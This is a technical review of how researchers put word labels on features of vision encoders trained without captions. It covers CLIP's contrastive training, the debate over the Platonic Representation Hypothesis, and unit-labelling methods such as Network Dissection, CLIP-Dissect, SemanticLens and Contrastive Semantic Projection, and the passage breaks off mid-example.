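# Labelling the features of vision models trained without text: methods and reliability

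## What it means to put words to a vision feature

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Other programs use this vector instead of the pixels to sort photographs into categories, retrieve similar pictures or estimate how far away things are. People, however, struggle to digest thousands of numbers at once and have developed language to describe the world concisely, as Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) observe in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*.

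Labelling a feature means attaching a word or short phrase, such as "striped" or "snow", to something the network computes. A good label lets a developer check whether a classifier relies on the object in the picture or on something incidental in the background. OpenAI's CLIP and related encoders learned from images paired with captions, so developers can compare their vectors directly with sentences. Classifiers that learn from category numbers and self-supervised encoders that learn from pictures alone have no such link to text, so any words for their features have to come from outside the model.

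### What there is to name

Moayeri and colleagues write an encoder as a function f that maps an image x to a vector f(x) of d numbers. This vector is the image's representation, and the set of possible vectors is the representation space. ResNet-50, for example, is an image classifier introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its last convolutional stage has 2,048 channels. Each channel is a 7 by 7 grid of values that record how strongly one learned pattern matches at 49 places in the image. The network averages each grid to a single number, and the 2,048 averages form the representation.

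Describing this whole vector in words amounts to captioning one image. More often, the aim is to label a part of the network in a way that holds across all images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly, as any function of the input that returns one number. Neurons, averaged ResNet channels and directions are all units. For a direction, the number is the dot product of a fixed vector w of length d with the representation.

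Directions matter because individual neurons may not have single meanings. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 paper on language models, summarises the prevailing view of transformers, which is that features correspond to directions and that a network has many more features than neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Many recent vision encoders are also transformers. If this view holds for a vision encoder, one neuron may take part in several unrelated features, in which case any single word for that neuron will be vague or wrong.

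A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding better directions. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

in which the directions d₁ to dₘ stay the same for all images and nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any given one. Each direction with its coefficient is a latent, and since the coefficient is one number, a latent is a unit. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to CLIP and to DINOv2, an encoder that never met a caption. In both cases training delivers latents with index numbers. Somebody still has to work out that latent 2,051 stands for, say, fur.

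Attention heads and MLP layers, the building blocks of a vision transformer, are called components and need separate treatment. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and each layer adds its output to a running total. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this structure to write CLIP's representation as a sum of contributions from individual heads and layers. Each contribution is a vector, so images can't be ranked by how strongly they activate a head until someone picks a direction within the head's output, and Oikarinen and colleagues leave heads out of their definition of a unit. Components can still have text labels. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues found a head in CLIP whose main directions matched descriptions of shapes.

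### What a heatmap leaves out

The most common way to explain an image classifier uses a coloured map instead of words. Methods such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction and, as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes, lay the result over the image.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet-50 that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The heatmap showed which regions drove the decision but didn't explain the mistake, because a highlighted trouser leg could have mattered for its colour, its folds or the ground behind it. The paper's method, also called CRAFT, collects a network's activations on many small crops of images and factorises them into a short list of recurring directions. Of the two directions that most influenced the astronaut's classification,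 one responded most strongly to crops showing dirt and the other to crops showing ski pants. Fel and colleagues explain that dirt is common in "shovel" images, and that people typically wear ski pants when they shovel snow.

This is a better explanation than the heatmap, but the words in it came from researchers, who looked at the crops and named the directions CRAFT had found. Another reader might have written "thick white fabric" instead of "ski pants", which would also describe an astronaut's suit.

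Gandelsman and colleagues point out that a heatmap also cannot represent size or shape, because neither has a particular location in an image. A heatmap concerns only one decision about one image, whereas a label for a direction applies to every image the network processes. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, notes that heatmaps give no insight into how the network encodes things internally.

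### Class labels, images alone, or captions

How easily a person can label a feature depends on what the encoder learned from. The supervised encoder ResNet-50, for example, was trained by He and colleagues on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. A final layer takes the 2,048 averages and produces 1,000 outputs, and training adjusts the whole network so that the correct class gets the highest score. Even this training usually doesn't involve words, because most classification datasets store each label as a number and keep the English names in a separate file. The network learns to produce, say, class 792, and a person looks up that 792 means "shovel".

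Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, on 142 million images without any text. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture. Each copy turns its crop into a probability distribution over a set of prototypes, which work like categories that nobody has defined. Training brings the student's distribution pₛ closer to the teacher's distribution pₜ by minimising −Σ pₜ log pₛ. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. In another task, some patches are masked in the student's input, and the student must match the teacher's output for those patches. To do well, the network has to give similar outputs for a dog's head and the same dog's flank, without being told what the animal is called. Human categories still influenced the data, because Oquab and colleagues selected images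 by their visual similarity to existing collections such as ImageNet-22k, which people had already sorted into classes.

Oquab and colleagues deliberately left out captions. They argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on them may lose pixel-level detail. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a larger successor with about 7 billion parameters. *UltraBench 2* (2026) gives its training set as 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. The model was connected to text only after the visual training. Encoders trained without captions are thus still in active development, so people who want to explain them cannot simply wait for CLIP to replace them.

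CLIP itself learned from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They first tried to have a network predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because the text people write next to pictures varies so widely. They switched to the easier problem of deciding which caption belongs to which image.

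### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a learned linear projection into a common space, which for the smaller transformer versions has 512 dimensions. In this space the similarity of an image vector u and a text vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions affect the result, which lies between −1 and 1.

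During training CLIP receives N images and their N captions at once and computes all N² similarities. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ, the temperature, is a learned number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores well above the others. A matching term asks the same of each caption with respect to the images, and the full objective is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which means that every training step set 32,768 correct pairings against more than a billion wrong ones. This is a contrastive objective: it rewards a caption for beating its rivals. Adding the same constant to every similarity would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 0.3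 means little until one knows what the competing texts scored.

An example in two dimensions shows how words come out of this. Suppose the image encoder maps a photograph to (0.6, 0.8), while the text encoder maps "dog" to (0.8, 0.6) and "cat" to (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product:

- photograph and "dog": 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- photograph and "cat": 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

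The photograph gets the label "dog". To turn the scores into probabilities, CLIP divides them by the temperature τ and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total. With τ = 0.07, the initial value in Radford and colleagues' training, "dog" receives about 99.4 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if the scores are not divided by the temperature.

This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The user lists candidate names, the text encoder turns them into vectors, and the name whose vector is closest to the image's becomes the label. On ImageNet the best CLIP model reached 76.2 per cent accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP did poorly on more specialised tasks, including classifying satellite photographs, detecting tumours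 and counting objects. Its accuracy also depends on how the names are worded. ImageNet uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine, for example, and the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word alone. Putting each name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. Methods that use CLIP to put words to another model's features inherit these weaknesses.

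If we replace the image encoder with ResNet-50, the photograph becomes a vector of 2,048 numbers, while "dog" remains a vector of 512. The dot product of the two is undefined because 1,536 entries of the image vector have no matching entry in the text vector.

An image-only encoder's vectors can't be reliably compared with CLIP's text vectors, even if they have the same length. For example, such an encoder might also produce two numbers, but with its space rotated a quarter-turn clockwise from CLIP's. It would map the photograph to (0.8, −0.6). The similarity to "dog" would then be 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and the similarity to "cat" would be 0.80, so the same photograph would get the label "cat". The rotation doesn't make the encoder worse, because it leaves the similarity between any two images unchanged and a linear classifier can undo it without losing accuracy. CLIP's image and text axes agree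 only because its two encoders were trained together.

### What a label claims

Labels matter most in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The second step is typically linear, so each concept's exact contribution to the result can be computed, as Moayeri and colleagues note. Suppose a bird photograph scores 0.9 for "beak" and 0.5 for "wings", and the class "bird" weights these scores by 2 and 1. The total is 2.3, of which "beak" contributes 1.8. If the "beak" score actually rises with blue sky, explaining the prediction by the beak is wrong, even though the arithmetic is correct.

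Faithfulness is the degree to which a label describes what the feature responds to or what it does. Oikarinen and colleagues define a kind of explanation for each by cutting the network at the unit's layer. An input-based explanation covers the part before the cut and describes which images produce a high activation and which do not. To check one, a researcher can run a varied set of images, called the probing set, through the network and compare the activations with the label. An output-based explanation covers the part after the cut and describes how the network's output changes when the unit's activation changes and everything else in its layer stays fixed. To check one, the researcher intervenes by setting the unit to a different value and measuring the change in output.

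What activates a feature and how the feature affects the output can call for different words. If Fel and colleagues interpret their astronaut image correctly, one direction in the ResNet responds to ski pants and raises the score for "shovel". "Ski pants" is then the right input-based label but a poor description of the effect. Oikarinen and colleagues consider both kinds of label equally important and report that most existing work is input-based. Any label based on the images that activate a unit most strongly is input-based. Even if such a label is accurate, it does not support the claim that a model made a decision because of the thing the label names.

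An encoder such as DINOv2 outputs a representation rather than class scores, so what a feature does depends on the classifier or segmentation program attached to the encoder. Describing a feature by its effect on the output therefore requires choosing such a program first. The same feature may decide the result in one application and have no influence in another.

Researchers can also measure a concept's effect on a model without access to its weights. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and Jackson, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find images that contain a named concept, masks the region where the concept appears and records how much the output of the model under study changes. The method works on captioning and satellite segmentation systems as well as on classifiers. It measures the concept's effect on the model as a whole but does not identify which unit or component carries the concept.

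## What an encoder trained without captions lacks

Most methods that explain a vision model in words work only on CLIP and its close relatives, because they need image and text vectors in one shared space (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*, 2025). Even concept bottleneck models depend on CLIP when nobody has labelled the concepts by hand. Their developers either train a concept layer to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores or look the concepts up in CLIP's space. An explanation of CLIP is of little use to the many organisations that already have a specialist classifier. Sammani and colleagues note that such classifiers typically outperform zero-shot models on their own task.

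People who say that a classifier trained without captions, or a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2, cannot be explained in words may mean that it has no matching text encoder, that retraining it on captions would be expensive and produce a different model, or that its features do not correspond to words. The first two claims follow directly from how developers build these models, but the third needs to be tested by experiment.

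### The missing text encoder and the cost of retraining

Anyone can download a text encoder and run it alongside DINOv2, but without joint training the two models' embedding spaces do not correspond.

One way to create the correspondence is to retrain the vision encoder with captions. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training CLIP takes 73,000 GPU-hours on V100s, compared with 1,000 for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Collecting captions at this scale is also expensive, as Scardecchia notes in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a survey of the DINO models.

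Retraining also changes how a model reaches its decisions, as Sammani and colleagues point out, and this is arguably a bigger problem than the cost. A hospital that wants to know why its classifier misread a scan learns little from the features of a second network trained differently. Developers can avoid this by freezing the vision encoder and training only a text component for it, but they are then limited to the information already in the encoder's features.

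### The same pictures with and without captions

CLIP usually works better than DINO as the visual part of a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images. This doesn't prove that captions give an encoder more nameable features, because CLIP's training set was also up to 100 times larger. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of image-caption pairs, and gave the captions only to CLIP. Both encoders were vision transformers of the same size, trained for 20 passes through the images with the same optimiser and learning rate.

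They first compared the CLIP and DINO encoders with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen encoder's outputs using labelled images. On ImageNet, the CLIP encoder reached 65.8 per cent accuracy and the DINO encoder 66.4 per cent. This matters for naming because a linear probe learns one direction per class, and each class has an English name. The directions for ImageNet's 1,000 class names therefore separate the images about equally well in both encoders, even though DINO was trained without captions.

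The results for narrower categories were more mixed. CLIP led by 74.7 to 54.1 per cent on car models and by 52.3 to 43.0 per cent on bird species, but DINO led by 80.7 to 78.7 per cent on flowers. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder distinguish visually similar categories, but the flower result does not fit this conclusion.

To find out which features CLIP and DINO each favour, researchers searched for image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object, or the same written text, in different styles. Pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style.

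A small numerical check partly supports this reading. For images that each contained a different letter or digit, the average cosine similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, which suggests that CLIP separates written characters better. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO's average was slightly lower than CLIP's, at 0.478 against 0.497. That gap is weak evidence because it is so small, and especially because cosine similarities from different models are not on a common scale.

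If DINO does lean towards colour and style, its features may still have names, but not the ones a researcher first thinks of. A concept bank, the list of words from which a method picks its labels, may contain only objects. The method would then wrongly label a feature that responds to pastel colours with the name of an object.

Liu and colleagues also connected each encoder to a language model using LLaVA-1.5, a design in which a small trained network passes image features to the language model. They tested the resulting systems on 20 multiple-choice question-answering benchmarks, first with the language model Vicuna-7B and then with Qwen2-7B. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

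| Type of question | CLIP + Vicuna | DINO + Vicuna | CLIP + Qwen2 | DINO + Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the encoders differed noticeably only on questions that required reading text in the image. With Qwen2, CLIP also led by almost four points on general questions, so the near-tie depends partly on the language model. Still, a language model can evidently get most of what it needs from features learned without captions.

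This is good evidence that DINO's representation as a whole contains much of what people put into words. It is much weaker evidence about single units, because the connecting network and the language model can combine all the numbers in the representation in complicated ways. The study is also small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues call for repeating it with billions of images.

### Written words as pictures

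An encoder trained without captions still receives text as pixels, because photographs contain street signs, packaging and posters. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked whether such encoders learn what written words mean or only what they look like. Earlier studies had suggested that DINOv2 learns only what they look like.

They built a vector for each word, which they call a word direction. They printed the word on 96 background photographs without any text and made a control version of each picture, in which a scrambled patch of the same colour replaced the letters. Writing f for the encoder and xₛ for background s, they computed

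m(w) = (1/96) Σₛ [ f(xₛ with word w) − f(xₛ with scrambled w) ]

and then subtracted the average of m over the whole vocabulary. The first subtraction removes most of the effect of the background and of having some marks in that place. The second removes what all words have in common. This shared part was large: in the median model it accounted for 88 per cent of the vectors' average squared length.

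If an encoder captures meaning, the direction for "germany" should lie close to the one for "berlin". Gjølbye and colleagues tested 60 country-capital pairs by checking whether the capital was among the country's ten nearest neighbours in a vocabulary of 1,561 words, names and invented words. They ran the same test on 150 pairs of synonyms. They also tested whether the directions for 200 written class names matched photographs of those classes. The written word "tiger", for example, passed if the average vector of tiger photographs was among the ten closest to its direction, out of 1,000 classes.

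Spelling could produce false successes, because words that look alike give similar pictures. The researchers therefore checked that related words shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length. They also tested whether nouns and brand names lie near others of their category. For this they sorted the words into groups with similar spelling and put equal numbers from each category in every group, so that spelling group alone could not predict category. Finally, they ran everything on an untrained vision transformer. It found 33 per cent of the words that differ from the query by one letter, such as "touch" for "torch", which shows how far overlapping pixels alone can go. It found almost no capitals:

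| Model | Capital found | Synonym found | Pictured class found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.645 |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| CLIP-B | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.855 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The two largest DINOv3 models thus do about as well as CLIP-B on capitals. The 0.05 lead means little because each figure has a standard error of about 0.06. The models also grouped nouns and brands by category about as often as CLIP-B did. Synonyms were much harder. No vision model reliably placed synonyms closer together than antonyms, while text encoders found 69 to 74 per cent of synonyms.

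DINOv2-G also has at least a billion parameters but performs like the untrained network, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Gjølbye and colleagues cannot explain why DINOv3-H matches words to photographs better than DINOv3-7B, the larger model it learned by imitating. Leaving out images with detected text lowered the average cosine only from 0.234 to 0.230, so the match does not come from writing in the class photographs.

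The source of the word meanings is also unclear. DINOv3 may have linked words in its Instagram training images to the things pictured around them, or to other words in the same image. Either way, an encoder trained without captions may still have learned from written language.

These results don't show that DINOv3's units can have accurate names. The experiment constructs a direction for a given word, whereas labelling means finding a word for a given neuron or sparse-autoencoder latent. The direction for "tiger" may be spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which responds to tigers in particular. At most, a picture of a word could serve as a crude text query for DINOv3-H, and it would fail for more than a third of the 200 names, even though the researchers chose them because each clearly names one class. It would be useless for DINOv2.

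In the same study, Gjølbye and colleagues trained DINOv3-H further on captioned photographs without visible text. Using four pictures per word, the retrained model found about 11 per cent of synonyms, up from 2 per cent, but it got worse at retrieving capitals. The nine other models they retrained hardly changed. Retraining is therefore a poor substitute for explaining the original model, because a label that fits the retrained DINOv3-H might not fit the version people use.

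### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect image-only encoders to have nameable features. It argues that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, images and sentences record the same world, so large enough models of either will arrive at similar representations.

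Their argument starts from an idealised world of events, in which every image and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event. They consider encoders trained to recognise which observations occur close together in time. At the optimum, and up to a constant, the dot product of two vectors equals

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often observations a and b occur together than they would by chance. If each event has exactly one image and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for both. An image encoder and a text encoder would then produce the same table of similarities. Two sets of vectors with the same table differ, once centred, only by a rotation or reflection, which one fixed linear map can undo for all images at once.

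Many sentences fit the same image, and vice versa. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two representations can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In line with this, they found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

They tested the hypothesis on images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten nearest captions according to a language model that had never processed an image. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share:

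score = average over i of |Nᵢ(images) ∩ Nᵢ(captions)| / 10

Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher with vision models, including DINOv2. The highest score was only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With their 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

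### Two objections from 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. This mostly affects measures that compare the whole table of similarities, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). For unrelated representations with d dimensions and n samples, the CKA score grows roughly in proportion to d/n instead of staying at zero. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

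The proposed correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and to recompute the score many times. The value τ that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 would thus shrink to about 0.17. If the reported score is the best over all layers, the researchers also take the best layer's score in every shuffle.

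Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours.

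Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the evidence from neighbours as well. Among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may include some that are only vaguely related to it, because the set contains nothing closer. Two models can then agree simply because there are so few candidates. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car.

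When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Looking for ten neighbours among 15 million is a much stricter test than looking for ten among 1,024. The score remained stable when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead. The two models therefore group items similarly by broad category but not by finer distinctions. The stricter test does not fully explain the drop, because scores for pairs of vision models, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, fell far less under the same enlargement.

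This is also a strong objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so what they call local agreement covers about 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues regard this agreement as the same coarse overlap under another name. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when reasoning benchmarks are used to measure ability, although the trend partly continues on Huh and colleagues' language-modelling measures.

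More detailed captions did not close the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues ranked all pairs of ImageNet images by their distance in each model, then compared the rankings. Vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement found among vision models, and captions beyond 100 to 250 words helped little. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with only the three main directions of variation and fell to 0.55 with the rest included. The remaining directions weren't noise, since each type of model ordered them consistently.

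Much of this dispute concerns how strict a test of similarity should be. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the competing criteria in a lattice (a partial ordering), with the convergence that the Platonic hypothesis claims at the top and the evidence for it, shared neighbours, near the bottom. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only for the neighbour measure. The evidence therefore supports overlap in broad categories much better than it supports a common representation.

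### What this implies for translating between models

If the Platonic hypothesis is right, translation should be easy. Huh and colleagues expect a simple function to connect two aligned representations, and suggest that people might find it even without paired examples. Under the weaker Aristotelian version, a translation could place an image near the right words but distort the distances, which would matter for a concept bottleneck model that uses the scores' numerical values. If Koepke and colleagues are right, a direct translation from DINOv2 to a language model should work for "dog" or "vehicle" but become unreliable for differences between two dogs.

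Researchers who label features often avoid this direct route and instead translate from the vision encoder into CLIP's image space, which CLIP's training has already linked to text. This relies on similarity between two vision models, for which the evidence is much more favourable. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks had more similar representations. Koepke and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.82 between the distances in DINOv2 and DINOv3. Paired examples are also easy to obtain, because any photograph can go through both encoders. But the translation cannot give different names to features that CLIP's text encoder treats alike, such as two textures that DINOv2 separates.

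Similarity scores also can't show whether a learned map between two encoders will work. For example, one encoder might map three images to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and another might produce the same vectors with the first number multiplied by 10. The first image's nearest neighbour changes from the second image to the third, so a neighbour test would count a disagreement. Yet a linear map that divides the first number by 10 recovers the original vectors exactly. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a good map, and the only way to find out is to fit one and test it, as Moayeri and colleagues did with some success for maps into CLIP's space.

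## Labelling a unit from the images that activate it

A unit turns every photograph into one number, so a researcher can label the unit by ranking photographs by that number and looking for what the highest ones have in common. The words in the label come from the photographs, which people and other models can also examine, so the method needs no map between two models' representation spaces. It therefore works on a ResNet channel, a DINOv2 neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent, whatever the encoder learned from.

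### From activations to a label

Most methods follow these steps:

1. Choose a probing set.
2. Run its images through the target model and record the unit's activation on each.
3. Collect candidate words.
4. Score how well each candidate fits the activations.
5. Give the unit the best-scoring word, or no word if none scores well enough.

The choice of probing set limits the possible labels, because some images will rank highest even if none shows what the unit mainly responds to. For a unit that responds to fractures in X-rays, the top 30 images in a set of holiday photographs might all show bare branches, which would suggest the label "branches".

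Researchers also have to choose how to reduce a unit's activations to one number per image. For a ResNet channel, they usually average the grid of activations, as the network itself does. A grid with one value of 49 and 48 zeros has the same average as a grid of 49 ones, so a strong match in one place can score the same as a faint match everywhere. Taking the maximum would separate the two cases, but a single stray match could then put an image at the top of the ranking.

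Even a well-chosen image contains much that is unrelated to the unit. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) therefore crop each top image to the region that contributed to the activation, leaving out everything that contributed less than 1 per cent of the highest value. Their cropping method does not yet exist for vision transformers such as DINOv2, so for those models they approximate it with enlarged spatial maps.

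### Where the candidate words come from

The best-known early method took its words from people. In Network Dissection (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used photographs in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to each object, part, material or colour. They highlighted the places where a unit's activation was in the top 0.5 per cent of its values over the whole set. For each concept they then computed the intersection over union:

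IoU = (pixels both highlighted and marked) / (pixels highlighted, marked or both)

Suppose a unit's highlighted area covers 1,000 pixels, annotators marked 2,000 pixels as "dog", and 300 pixels belong to both. The union has 2,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues accepted a label when the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two areas of equal size reach it when about 8 per cent of each area overlaps the other.

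Annotating pixels is laborious, and a unit can only get a name that the annotators used. In 2022, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced the fixed list of names with MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of the image regions that activate units. MILAN favours descriptions that are more probable for the given unit than for units in general. Describe-and-Dissect (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing captioning model, so it needs no such training. It captions each of the images that most activate a unit, then uses a language model to condense the captions into a few candidate labels.

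Newer vision-language models can process many images at once. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give such a model a 3 by 3 grid of a unit's top images and request three concepts of at most four words each. They add these to a concept bank of ImageNet-21k class names. Combining the two makes sense because class names include few words for styles, actions or settings, while a captioning model may keep describing the most conspicuous object.

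### Scoring the candidates with CLIP

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, replaced the annotators with CLIP. For each image x in the probing set, CLIP gives a probability p(t|x) to every word t in the concept bank, using the zero-shot procedure. The target model gives the unit's activation on the same images. A word fits if its probability is high where the activation is high. In the version its developers preferred, the score is

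score(t) = Σₓ log[1 + wₓ(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

where wₓ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how surely image x belongs to the unit's top images. If wₓ is 0, the image adds log 1 = 0 and has no influence. If wₓ is 1, it adds log p(t|x), which is a heavy penalty when CLIP finds the word improbable. The last term lowers the score of words that suit almost any set of images, and λ sets how strongly.

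The last term can change which label scores highest. Suppose two images each have weight 1, λ is 1, and CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.4 and "dog" a probability of 0.2 on both images. The first term is −1.83 for "animal" and −3.22 for "dog", so "animal" scores higher on that term alone. If the general probabilities p(t) are 0.1 for "animal" and 0.005 for "dog", the full scores are 0.47 and 2.08, and the unit gets the label "dog".

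CLIP never receives the target model's vectors here, so their length doesn't matter. The two models only have to process the same photographs.

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, also keeps the models apart but represents the unit as a point in CLIP's space. It averages the CLIP vectors F(x) of the unit's m top images,

ϑ = (1/m) Σₓ F(x)

and chooses the word whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to ϑ. If no similarity reaches a threshold, the unit stays unlabelled. Dreyer and colleagues also subtract the similarity to an empty caption template, and report that this makes the labels more faithful.

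Because each unit has one vector, a developer can also search for units by word. Entering "snow" returns the units whose top images are closest to it. The average works less well for a unit with two meanings. If half of the top images show dogs and the other half cars, ϑ lies between the two, and the label will mention at most one of them.

The number of images matters too. Dreyer and colleagues found that ϑ stabilises by about 30 images on ImageNet. When Bouanani and colleagues increased the number from 30 to 100 for ResNet-50, SemanticLens labels became 14 per cent worse on the study's main measure, because SemanticLens gives weakly activating images as much weight as strongly activating ones. CLIP-Dissect labels became only 5 per cent worse.

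### Running experiments on a unit

Everything described so far relies on the photographs that happen to be in the probing set. In its last step, Describe-and-Dissect instead used an image generator to produce pictures for each candidate label, ran them through the target model and kept the label whose pictures activated the unit most.

MAIA (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model with access to software tools to choose the experiments. The model could retrieve a unit's top images, generate or edit pictures, and measure the unit's activation on them. It used the results to revise its hypothesis and plan the next test. For example, if all the top images showed cats in cardboard boxes, the model could generate an empty box and a cat on a sofa and compare the activations.

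These interventions change the input, so they still support an input-based label. They are better evidence than a ranking of existing photographs, because the experimenter can vary one thing at a time. But they take more work per unit, and the image generator may change the lighting or background along with the object.

### When two things appear together

Top images most often mislead when another object regularly appears alongside the one the unit responds to. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cartons. Many photographs of cartons show a cat inside, so a method that relies on the top images may label the unit "cat". Averaging the images removes a background that differs from picture to picture, but not an object that appears in almost all of them. Adding more pictures of cats in cartons doesn't help either.

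The remedy is to find images that resemble the top ones but hardly activate the unit. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues did this in FALCON (2023). They collected words for the top images and for these contrast images, then removed every word that appeared in both lists. This is crude, because a word in both lists can still be partly relevant. According to Bouanani and colleagues, only about 20 per cent of individual neurons met FALCON's criteria for an explanation, and Kalibhat and colleagues turned to groups of neurons instead.

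Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), which Bouanani and colleagues introduced in April 2026, subtracts vectors instead of words. For each top image x⁺, it searches the probing set for the most similar image x⁻, by CLIP's measure, on which the unit's activation is below its own average. Let φ⁺ and φ⁻ be the CLIP vectors of the two images, both with length 1. CSP computes

v(γ) = φ⁺ − γ (φ⁺ · φ⁻) φ⁻

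The dot product measures how much of φ⁺ points in the direction of φ⁻, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to remove. CSP then adds up the results for all the top images, weighting each by the unit's activation, and scores each word by its dot product with the sum.

For the carton unit, suppose CLIP's vectors for "carton" and "cat" have length 1 and are at right angles. A top image has the vector 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat, since the cat is more conspicuous than the box. The contrast image shows only a cat, so φ⁻ is the "cat" vector and the dot product is 0.8. This gives

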